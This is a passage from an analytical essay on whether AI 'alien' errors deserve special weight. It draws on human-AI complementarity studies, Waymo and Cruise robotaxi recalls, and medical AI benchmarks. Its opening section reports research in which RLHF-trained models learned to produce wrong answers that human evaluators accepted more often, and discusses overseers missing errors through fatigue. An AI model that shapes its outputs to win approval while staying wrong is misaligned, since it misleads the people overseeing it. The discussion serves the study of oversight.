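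Illegal chess positions would be among the first errors to disappear when a model is trained against mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining errors would look right to reviewers, either because people make the same mistakes or because nobody thought to check. After such training, the errors that look most humanlike may be the most dangerous, and a penalty on visibly alien errors would mostly apply to errors that reviewers would catch anyway.

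An early experiment supports the argument. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after training on human approval or an automatic stand-in for it. People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on question answering and 18.3 on programming. The trained models' programs also contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, so more careful reviewers might have done better. Current models and training methods also differ from those in the experiment.

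Bowkis and colleagues limit their argument to hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment implies about a future model's safety. If code has to pass thorough tests, or a proof has to pass a proof checker, training can remove errors that no human reviewer would have noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

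In most fields, later work eventually exposes the errors that reviewers miss. Physicists believed for much of the 19th century that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

Overseers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to how alien the errors are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several: agents produce more material than anyone can read, people stop paying attention after approving many requests, they tend to accept automated suggestions, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Someone approving their two-hundredth request of the day could easily let through an error that any colleague might have made. If developers then train on those approvals,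 they reinforce the error. Sending overseers fewer, better-chosen requests would help with both alien and humanlike errors, whereas making the errors more humanlike would not reduce fatigue.

### How unlike errors can help

Unfamiliar errors can help overseers as well as hinder them, because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the system will agree with it whenever it is wrong.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A checker answers the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, and a slow but reliable investigator settles every disagreement. Compare three possible checkers:

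| Checker | Checker's own errors | Disagreements to investigate | AI errors found | AI errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy of the AI | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A person who makes all the AI's errors and 10 more | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A person whose errors are independent of the AI's | 20 | 26 | 8 | 2 |

The person with independent errors is wrong twice as often as the AI but catches eight of the AI's ten mistakes. Making the AI's errors more humanlike would move this person's results towards those in the second row, where checking achieves nothing. An evaluator who penalised alien errors could therefore make human oversight worse.

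This depends on the checker doing the task independently, because an overseer who reads through an AI's answer looking for familiar mistakes may well miss an alien one. The example also depends on the investigator. If the person overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, they would correct 8 answers and spoil 18, leaving the team worse than the AI alone.

Real teams often have this problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Against that second baseline, teams gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. As AI improves, teams will presumably do worse than the AI alone on more tasks, unless people find better ways to combine the answers.

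Theory gives some idea of when it is safe to combine human and AI answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that some strategies guarantee an improvement, even when the decision maker is unsure how good the human's information is compared with the AI's, if their errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that people who treat correlated advice as independent can decide worse with AI help than without it. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time about a condition that half of patients have. If both say yes and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is about 94%. If they always make the same errors, it is 80%, so a doctor who wrongly assumes independence and operates at 90% confidence would operate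 when they shouldn't.

The largest test on safety tasks suggests that there is something to gain but that it is hard to get. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception, unsafe actions by agents, bias and factual accuracy. They took the most common answer among three human raters and compared it with the answer from an AI model. In every 1,000 questions, the results were roughly as follows:

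| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 498 | 127 |
| Humans wrong | 155 | 220 |

The AI was right 65.3% of the time and the humans 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two different models. A second opinion from a human therefore added more than one from another model, even though the humans were ordinary online workers.

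But the 78.0% overstates what a real team could achieve, because some of the humans' correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on half of the AI's errors. Someone who always knew when to trust the coin over the AI would be right 82.7% of the time, but nobody can know that. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models still made many mistakes, so a team will gain less where AI is more accurate.

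None of the methods tested for choosing between the model's and the humans' answers worked consistently. Most relied on how confident the model and the humans were. Across 260 configurations, even the best method for each configuration averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the model and the humans. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result on 1,586 questions. Humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but choosing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

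Showing people the AI's suggestions seems to remove much of the advantage. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw a model's three most likely answers with reasons for each, their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. It rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figure would miss that the raters had become much less useful as a check on the model. The comparison doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but the game-testing study found the same pattern.

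Help of this kind can also draw attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written code reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

Shi and colleagues suggest having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or giving them search results and evidence without the AI's answer. Either would keep the human's errors more independent of the AI's. But overseers would have to do more of the work themselves, which is practical for a sample of important decisions but not for everything an agent does in a day.

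## What does self-driving show?

Self-driving cars are a good test of these arguments because there is so much data on them. Companies that run robotaxis in the US must report their crashes to the government, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. The usual criterion is positive risk balance, which requires self-driving cars to cause less total harm than human drivers.

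The idea owes a lot to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they promised at least to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission thus treated a positive balance as necessary. Much of the disagreement over robotaxis is about whether it is also sufficient.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these totals:

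| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for fatal crashes. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, there would be only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

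Waymo's own researchers built the human benchmark, but they published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. They took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluded freeways, and divided by official estimates of the miles people drive there. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but counting crashes per mile would make it appear to crash twice as often.

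The researchers then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where robotaxis drive most. Location matters, as the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, they raised the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal study estimates that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They did not make this correction for serious injuries or airbags, which if anything favours the human drivers.

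The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and its human average includes drivers who are drunk or texting. But only very large errors could cancel out reductions of this size, so Waymo very probably has a positive risk balance on city streets.

Waymo's crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. In 88 of its 183 injury crashes (48%), one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so many of these may be people driving into robotaxis, perhaps because the robotaxis brake where a person wouldn't. If so, the braking is an alien error that other drivers sometimes fail to handle. But human drivers would have had 169 such crashes, so Waymo had only about half as many. Penalizing the unusual pattern would make Waymo look worse on a type of crash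 that it has made rarer.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The trouble had begun in April, when robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported both sets of incidents to the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It explained that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

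The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists at least eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then released another update, but three more robotaxis drove into closed lanes on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

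Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways. It cited three robotaxis that had entered the same closure on US Route 101 on November 5, presumably among the eight, and another that tried the next day to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets too and recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries and was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic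 Control* (2026)).

Waymo's crash record can't show that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. The benchmark leaves freeways out because, Waymo says, it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The results for city streets may not carry over, because almost half of the total reduction in injury crashes came from crashes between vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. Robotaxis had 15 such injury crashes, compared with 404 in the benchmark. These limits weaken the view that the regulator is restricting a safer driver over harmless mistakes.

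Filling this gap would take a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash per 20 million freeway miles. Waymo's cars would then need to drive about 60 million freeway miles without such a crash before the company could be 95% confident that their crash rate is lower.

"Harmless" is also too strong, because eleven entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. The real uncertainty is greater, because robotaxis that enter the same closure minutes apart aren't independent tests. Even at a 1% risk per entry, we would expect 0.24 collisions from the 24 entries Waymo reported between April and November, and some such collisions would involve workers on foot. That is not negligible next to the three serious crashes in Waymo's entire record on city streets.

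### What would people use instead?

Whether the ban reduces harm depends on how people travel without freeway robotaxis. Waymo still operates on California's other streets, so some passengers will take a slower robotaxi trip, and others will ride with a human driver.

Suppose a trip is 12 miles by freeway or 15 miles by ordinary streets. Assume again that human drivers have one serious-injury crash per 20 million freeway miles, and that Waymo would have 80% fewer. For a million such trips, the expected numbers of serious-injury crashes are:

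| How people travel | Serious-injury crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| Waymo by freeway | 0.12 |
| Waymo by ordinary streets | 0.17 |
| Human driver by freeway | 0.60 |

The ban would lead to 0.05 extra crashes per million trips if every passenger stayed with Waymo, and 0.48 if they all switched to human drivers. But the 80% is a guess. If Waymo were only as safe on freeways as human drivers, passengers who switched to human drivers would be no less safe than before the ban, and those who took a Waymo on ordinary streets would be considerably safer.

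Whether robotaxis in general reduce crashes also depends on what travel they replace. Waymo argues that its service could only increase total crashes if it raised overall driving by more than 80%. This seems to be a mistake, because even a small increase in driving would add crashes if every passenger would otherwise have taken a train. At Waymo's current rates, the service reduces injury crashes as long as each robotaxi mile replaces at least 0.18 miles of human driving, so if every passenger would otherwise have driven, its cars could cover more than five times the distance before injury crashes rose. Waymo probably meets this threshold, since many passengers would otherwise take a taxi or their own car.

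On balance, the restriction seems reasonable. It applied only to the roads where the cars kept failing, much as Durán recommends for algorithms that repeat a serious error. Earlier fixes had also not worked. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV noted the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The case for a ban would weaken if Waymo collected good evidence that its cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways, or if most passengers turned out to be switching to human drivers.

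None of this depends on whether the errors are alien. If human taxi drivers from one company had repeatedly driven into construction zones, even after retraining, a regulator would have had much the same reasons to act.

### Which of the failures are alien?

People also drive into construction zones. Roughly 900 people a year die in work-zone crashes in the US, according to crash records, though many of these crashes happen in open lanes. A sober driver who can see a row of cones will hardly ever drive between them, but several competent drivers might follow one another into a badly marked closure. Most of the closed-lane entries therefore look alien, but to classify a particular one, an evaluator would want to show people the footage from the car's cameras.

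Illegal passing of school buses is a clearer case. When a US school bus stops and flashes its red lights, other drivers must stop so that children can cross. Human drivers often fail to stop, around 40 million times a year according to the association of state school-transport directors, which extrapolated from a one-day count by bus drivers. Waymo's robotaxis made a different error. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing, which a person who had already stopped would rarely do.

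This difference could matter to a child. Someone waiting to cross will naturally take a stopped car as a sign that it is safe to go, whereas a car that never slows gives some warning. If children read cars this way, they would be worse at avoiding the alien version of the error, and it would deserve more weight because it would be caught less often. This is only a plausible guess. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions in the filing, and nobody has measured how children react.

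It is also hard to say whether robotaxis pass stopped school buses more often than people do. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 40 million passings is about 12 per million miles. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 passings by robotaxis by January 2026. At the human rate, 23 passings would take just under two million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in the city by June, so they had probably driven more than two million by January, which would make their rate lower. But the Austin figure comes from cameras on one district's buses, and a fair comparison would account for how many stopped buses each driver meets.

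Waymo considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on a recall. It also said a software update in November 2025 had made its cars better than human drivers around buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). The Austin school district then reported five more illegal passings that month. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after the update. Even if Waymo is right about human drivers, that doesn't show the update worked. If a company says it has fixed a fault when it hasn't, it may be wrong about its other fixes too.

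The error behind Waymo's second November recall is the most clearly alien of these. Robotaxis would stop when a police officer signalled them to, but might not stay stopped (界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026)). This recall did follow a collision. Claims Journal reports that a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A competent human driver would know that the officer was still there. Waymo had already updated its software by November 6.

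### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

The worst known case of this kind happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

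The software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, which is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it dragged the woman. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. The dragging was therefore an alien error, although a human driver might well have hit her too. An injury count would include one serious crash with or without the dragging, even though the dragging must have made her injuries worse. Evaluators can capture this difference by measuring severity more finely, without adding a penalty for alien errors.

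In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one serious-injury crash per 4.7 million miles. At those rates, this one fault would cause between 5% and 47% as many serious crashes per mile as human drivers have from all causes. The low figure would barely change a comparison with people, but the high one would be a large problem under any scoring method, because Cruise's cars had other faults too.

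California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension isn't good evidence of how regulators respond to alien errors, because the DMV also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging.

In both the Cruise crash and the collision involving the police officer, a car acted as if a person who was out of sight no longer mattered, even though the two companies wrote their software separately. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a useful test. Developers could stage many scenes in which a person goes out of view behind a van, under a bumper or between parked cars, and see whether the car still allows for them. The strongest reason these cases give for paying special attention to alien errors is that an error no competent person would make can point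 to a missing ability, which may cause other failures that look quite different.

### Is a lower crash rate enough?

Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car can reduce total harm and still not be safe. They worry that it could shift risk from one group to another, for example by protecting its passengers while injuring more pedestrians. They also worry that it could drive negligently in certain situations. A person who runs a red light can't avoid a fine by pointing to twenty years of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to let a computer do so.

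They also point out that US regulators don't judge cars by net risk. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if they perform well in other ways. For self-driving software, the defect is usually a behaviour, such as moving off too early near a school bus.

Waymo's data partly answer the worry about shifting risk. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures don't suggest that its cars protect passengers at the expense of people outside. But they don't separate out road workers or children near school buses, and the freeway entries put construction crews at risk while passengers benefited from a faster trip.

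The argument from negligence is less convincing by itself. We fine careful drivers for running red lights partly to make them and others more careful. If the fines caused more crashes, few people would want to keep them. But defenders of positive risk balance can still accept most recalls. Suppose a software update stops cars from entering closed lanes and has no side effects. The update then reduces total harm, however safe the car already was. Comparing the car with a human driver matters only when the remedy is to take the car off the road, because a human may then take its place.

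Regulators can reasonably demand more of robotaxis than of people, partly because robotaxis are easier to correct. Waymo can update every car it owns within weeks, so leaving a known fault in place is harder to excuse than it would be if the company had no quick fix, as is the case with the human drivers responsible for 40 million illegal passings a year.

However, defect rules cover humanlike errors too. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Human drivers often do this, and Tesla knew of no resulting crashes. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)), another mistake that people often make. In both cases, the regulator treated a humanlike behaviour as a defect because it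 was dangerous.

Waymo accepts part of Koopman and Widen's position. It says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough, and relies instead on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts possible hazards into types and sets criteria that its software must meet before release. In principle, this should catch a dangerous behaviour even if the cars' average safety record is excellent. But Waymo used this process to approve the software that drove into closed lanes, and then to approve an update that failed to stop it.

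Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study to argue against holding back robotaxis until they are perfect. In the study's model, introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against banning robotaxis altogether, but a much weaker one against keeping them off freeways for a few months while Waymo fixes a fault.

Waymo also argues that its cars must be able to handle the difficult situations people face, because otherwise its crash rate would be higher. This is reasonable for situations that come up every day, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But a situation that arises once in ten million miles could go badly every time and hardly affect the overall rate. Koopman and Widen's approach is more useful for such rare situations, because it sets a separate limit on each dangerous behaviour.

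### The careful and competent driver

British law combines the two approaches. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes the roads safer overall. The first aim sets a higher standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The second resembles a positive risk balance. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic laws. This requirement would cover passing school buses or driving into closed lanes, even when nobody gets hurt.

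Waymo's record would probably meet the higher standard on city streets. Suppose that impaired, distracted and reckless drivers account for 10% of the miles in the human benchmark but half of the serious crashes. Careful drivers would then have had about 32 serious crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, instead of the benchmark's 58. Waymo had three, which is 91% fewer than 32. The actual shares are uncertain because, as Waymo points out, nobody keeps good records of how many miles drunk people drive.

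It is harder to say what a careful and competent driver would have done in a single incident. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that she had run out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. Using a model of a fully attentive human driver, Waymo estimated that a person would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. That impact would have had more than five times as much energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations.

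Waymo's comparison is fair on reaction times. Its model represents a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver. But the comparison starts with the human driver also travelling at 17 miles per hour. A careful driver who saw children arriving at school and a large vehicle blocking the view might have slowed down beforehand.

The approach speed makes a big difference. In Waymo's model, the attentive driver slows from 17 to 14 miles per hour. If the same driver had approached at 10, braking just as hard over the same distance would have brought the car below 3 miles per hour. The car would also have had more distance to brake, because it would have travelled less far before the driver reacted. So a driver with ordinary human reactions who approached at 10 could have hit the child more gently than the robotaxi did, or missed her. Whether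 a competent driver would have been going that slowly is a matter of judgement, and probably depends on how many children were about and how much of the pavement was visible.

Regulators have found it easier to quantify reaction times than caution. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. There is no similarly simple model for how much to slow down near a school. Regulators could show experienced drivers recordings of the approach to a collision, leaving out the collision itself, and ask how fast they would be going.

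The Santa Monica crash also makes it harder to argue for penalising alien errors. It injured a child, but hitting someone who runs out from behind a parked vehicle is one of the most humanlike errors a car can make. The closed-lane entries were stranger and injured nobody. With a large enough penalty for alien errors, those entries would score worse than the crash because they were strange. The better reason to worry about them is that they could have injured the construction workers.

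Evaluators don't need an elaborate model of a competent driver to test how cars handle closed lanes, because everyone agrees that the cars should stay out. They could test how often they do. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 varied closures without entering one, on test tracks, in realistic simulations or with a safety driver on board, Waymo could be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand. California has said it will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A test like this would be much better evidence of that than another hundred million miles on city streets.

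## What does medical AI show?

Robotaxi companies can count crashes, but a wrong diagnosis may not come to light for months, if ever. Most evaluations of medical AI therefore use simulated cases rather than following patients' outcomes.

On simulated cases, the average looks very good. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. As Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, it works through a case in steps, asking about the patient's history, ordering tests and revising its hypotheses as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these accuracy figures:

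| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, MAI-DxO made 17 errors per hundred, compared with 64 for physicians who could look things up. Its errors would have to do almost four times as much harm on average as the physicians' errors for it to do more harm overall. On the emergency cases, they would have to do about 2.7 times as much.

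The comparison is a bit unfair to the physicians, who worked alone. A generalist would normally refer the hard cases to specialists, and the study didn't include specialist teams. It also didn't measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians.

### What diagnostic accuracy leaves out

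*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which a language model compared each diagnosis with the published one and scored it from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis. A 3 meant the diagnosis had the right general kind of disease but a major mistake, for example about its cause or location. A 1 meant the diagnosis was completely wrong and would probably lead to harmful care.

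Accuracy counts a diagnosis scored 3 and a diagnosis scored 1 as the same error. If Microsoft's new study used the same cut-off, MAI-DxO's 17 errors per hundred cases could be mostly near misses or mostly dangerously wrong. Microsoft could show which by publishing the distribution of scores. The scores wouldn't show which errors were alien, since a good doctor can also be completely wrong about a rare disease. But physicians diagnosed cases from the same benchmark, so Microsoft could check how many of the system's wrong answers a physician also gave.

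Accuracy also doesn't measure harm done while reaching a diagnosis. When someone in the simulation orders a test that the real patient never had, another language model makes up a plausible result. Nori and colleagues chose this design because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. A bizarre request for a biopsy therefore only adds to the estimated bill, whereas in a hospital the biopsy could injure the patient.

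### Harmful advice

A correct diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested what AI systems recommend that doctors do next. They took questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, changed details to protect patients' privacy, and kept 100 cases from ten specialties. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each one. Adding ten variants of each case brought the benchmark to 1,100 tasks.

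The physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A plan should include actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less, while anything in between is equivocal. A mistake could do severe harm if the action is rated 1 or 9, moderate harm if it is rated 2 or 8, and mild harm if it is rated 3 or 7. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

Mild, moderate and severe actions have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and equivocal ones a weight of one-third. A partly covered action, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit. Precision, $P$, is the weighted share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate, counting only those that match an action on the list. Recall, $R$, is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. The score combines the two:

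$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the dose, referring her urgently to an allergist, ordering blood tests and telling her which symptoms to watch for. The automatic grader found no errors in that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction, and a warning that the next reaction might be worse.

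To see how the weights work, suppose that the experts thought it could do severe harm not to hold the dose (24), moderate harm to leave out the referral or the warning (8 each), and mild harm to leave out the blood tests (1). Suppose they also rated going ahead with the infusion as severely harmful (24). Four possible plans would then score as follows:

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Score | Score if all actions had equal weight |
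|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all four appropriate actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the blood tests | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Leaves out holding the dose | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Gives the infusion and the warning only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The second and third plans each leave out one action, so they tie if every action counts equally. Weighting the actions separates the plans without judging which error is more alien. The worst plan is arguably humanlike, since a doctor might also give in to a patient who has few other options and wants to go on.

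The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues tried a range of them and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking more reliable, but it's no reason to think that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital using the score to choose between a model with a few severe errors and one with many mild ones would need to decide for itself how much worse a severe error is.

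### Errors of omission

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The worst system's rate was about a third lower than the rate for doing nothing, and the best system's was about 92% lower. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

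Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doctors often make this kind of error, so it is hardly alien, but it can be very hard to catch. A reader can see and question a dangerous drug in a plan, but has to think of a missing test independently to notice its absence. Wu and colleagues point out that a trusted answer that is incomplete "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". A penalty on alien errors would therefore miss most of this harm.

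These rates probably overstate the danger in practice. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if a plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omitted actions were counselling or follow-up, which models and doctors may not treat as part of answering a colleague's question. The rates also apply only if a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete. They are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many patients will be harmed.

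### Details that shouldn't matter

The ten variants of each case add or change details, such as an item of medical history. Specialists chose changes that would alter how the case looked but not the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though scores fell less for the clinical tools than for general models.

This looks a lot like what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a strange error, in which a seemingly irrelevant change makes the output radically wrong. The specialists thought these changes were irrelevant, but a lower score doesn't mean the advice became radically wrong, because a model can lose points by leaving out a few moderately useful tests.

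Some of the drop may also be random. Wu and colleagues plotted each model's worst-case score against the number of variants, and a worst score tends to fall with more attempts even if the details have no effect. Suppose a model's score on a case is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8 on each run. Its average is 0.70, but the worst of 11 attempts will average about 0.62. Checking an answer by asking again will often expose a random error but may not expose one triggered by a detail.

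The benchmark also can't show whether doctors would have done better, because the physicians in the study saw only the original cases. Irrelevant details might well have lowered their scores too, as the choice of food did in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment.

To find strange errors, evaluators could run each version of a case many times and look for severe errors that are common in one version and rare in another. They could then ask specialists whether the advice was radically wrong. Recommending the melanoma patient's infusion only when her record mentioned an old knee operation would count as a strange error, but omitting her blood tests for the same reason would not.

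### What doctors did with the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians wrote plans for six cases each. They had ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat assistant running GPT-5.4 for two, and any resources they liked for the other two. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone.

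One reason is that many of them hardly used the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 sent it any messages, and when they did, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Plans written with AI scored considerably higher than those written without it. But AI may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who chose to use it may have differed in skill or used it on different cases.

Physicians also left out many appropriate actions the assistant had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant as they used it, evidently because each had thought of things the other missed.

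This is more encouraging than Shi and colleagues' results, in which people and AI also made different errors but nobody had a reliable way to choose between their answers. A doctor can combine two lists of actions instead of choosing between them. If the doctor's plan covers 60% of what the patient needs and the AI's covers 70%, the combined plan covers at least 70%, and 88% if their omissions are independent.

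Simply merging the lists has drawbacks that the score mostly doesn't reflect. The raters considered only medical harm, not money, so a dozen pointless but harmless tests would barely lower the score. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than doctors do, which substantially raises projected costs. The physicians may also have left some items out deliberately, or because they were too obvious to write down.

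In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study at Google, nine primary-care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios based on clinical guidance. When the physicians could see AI recommendations, the share of plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because they left out less.

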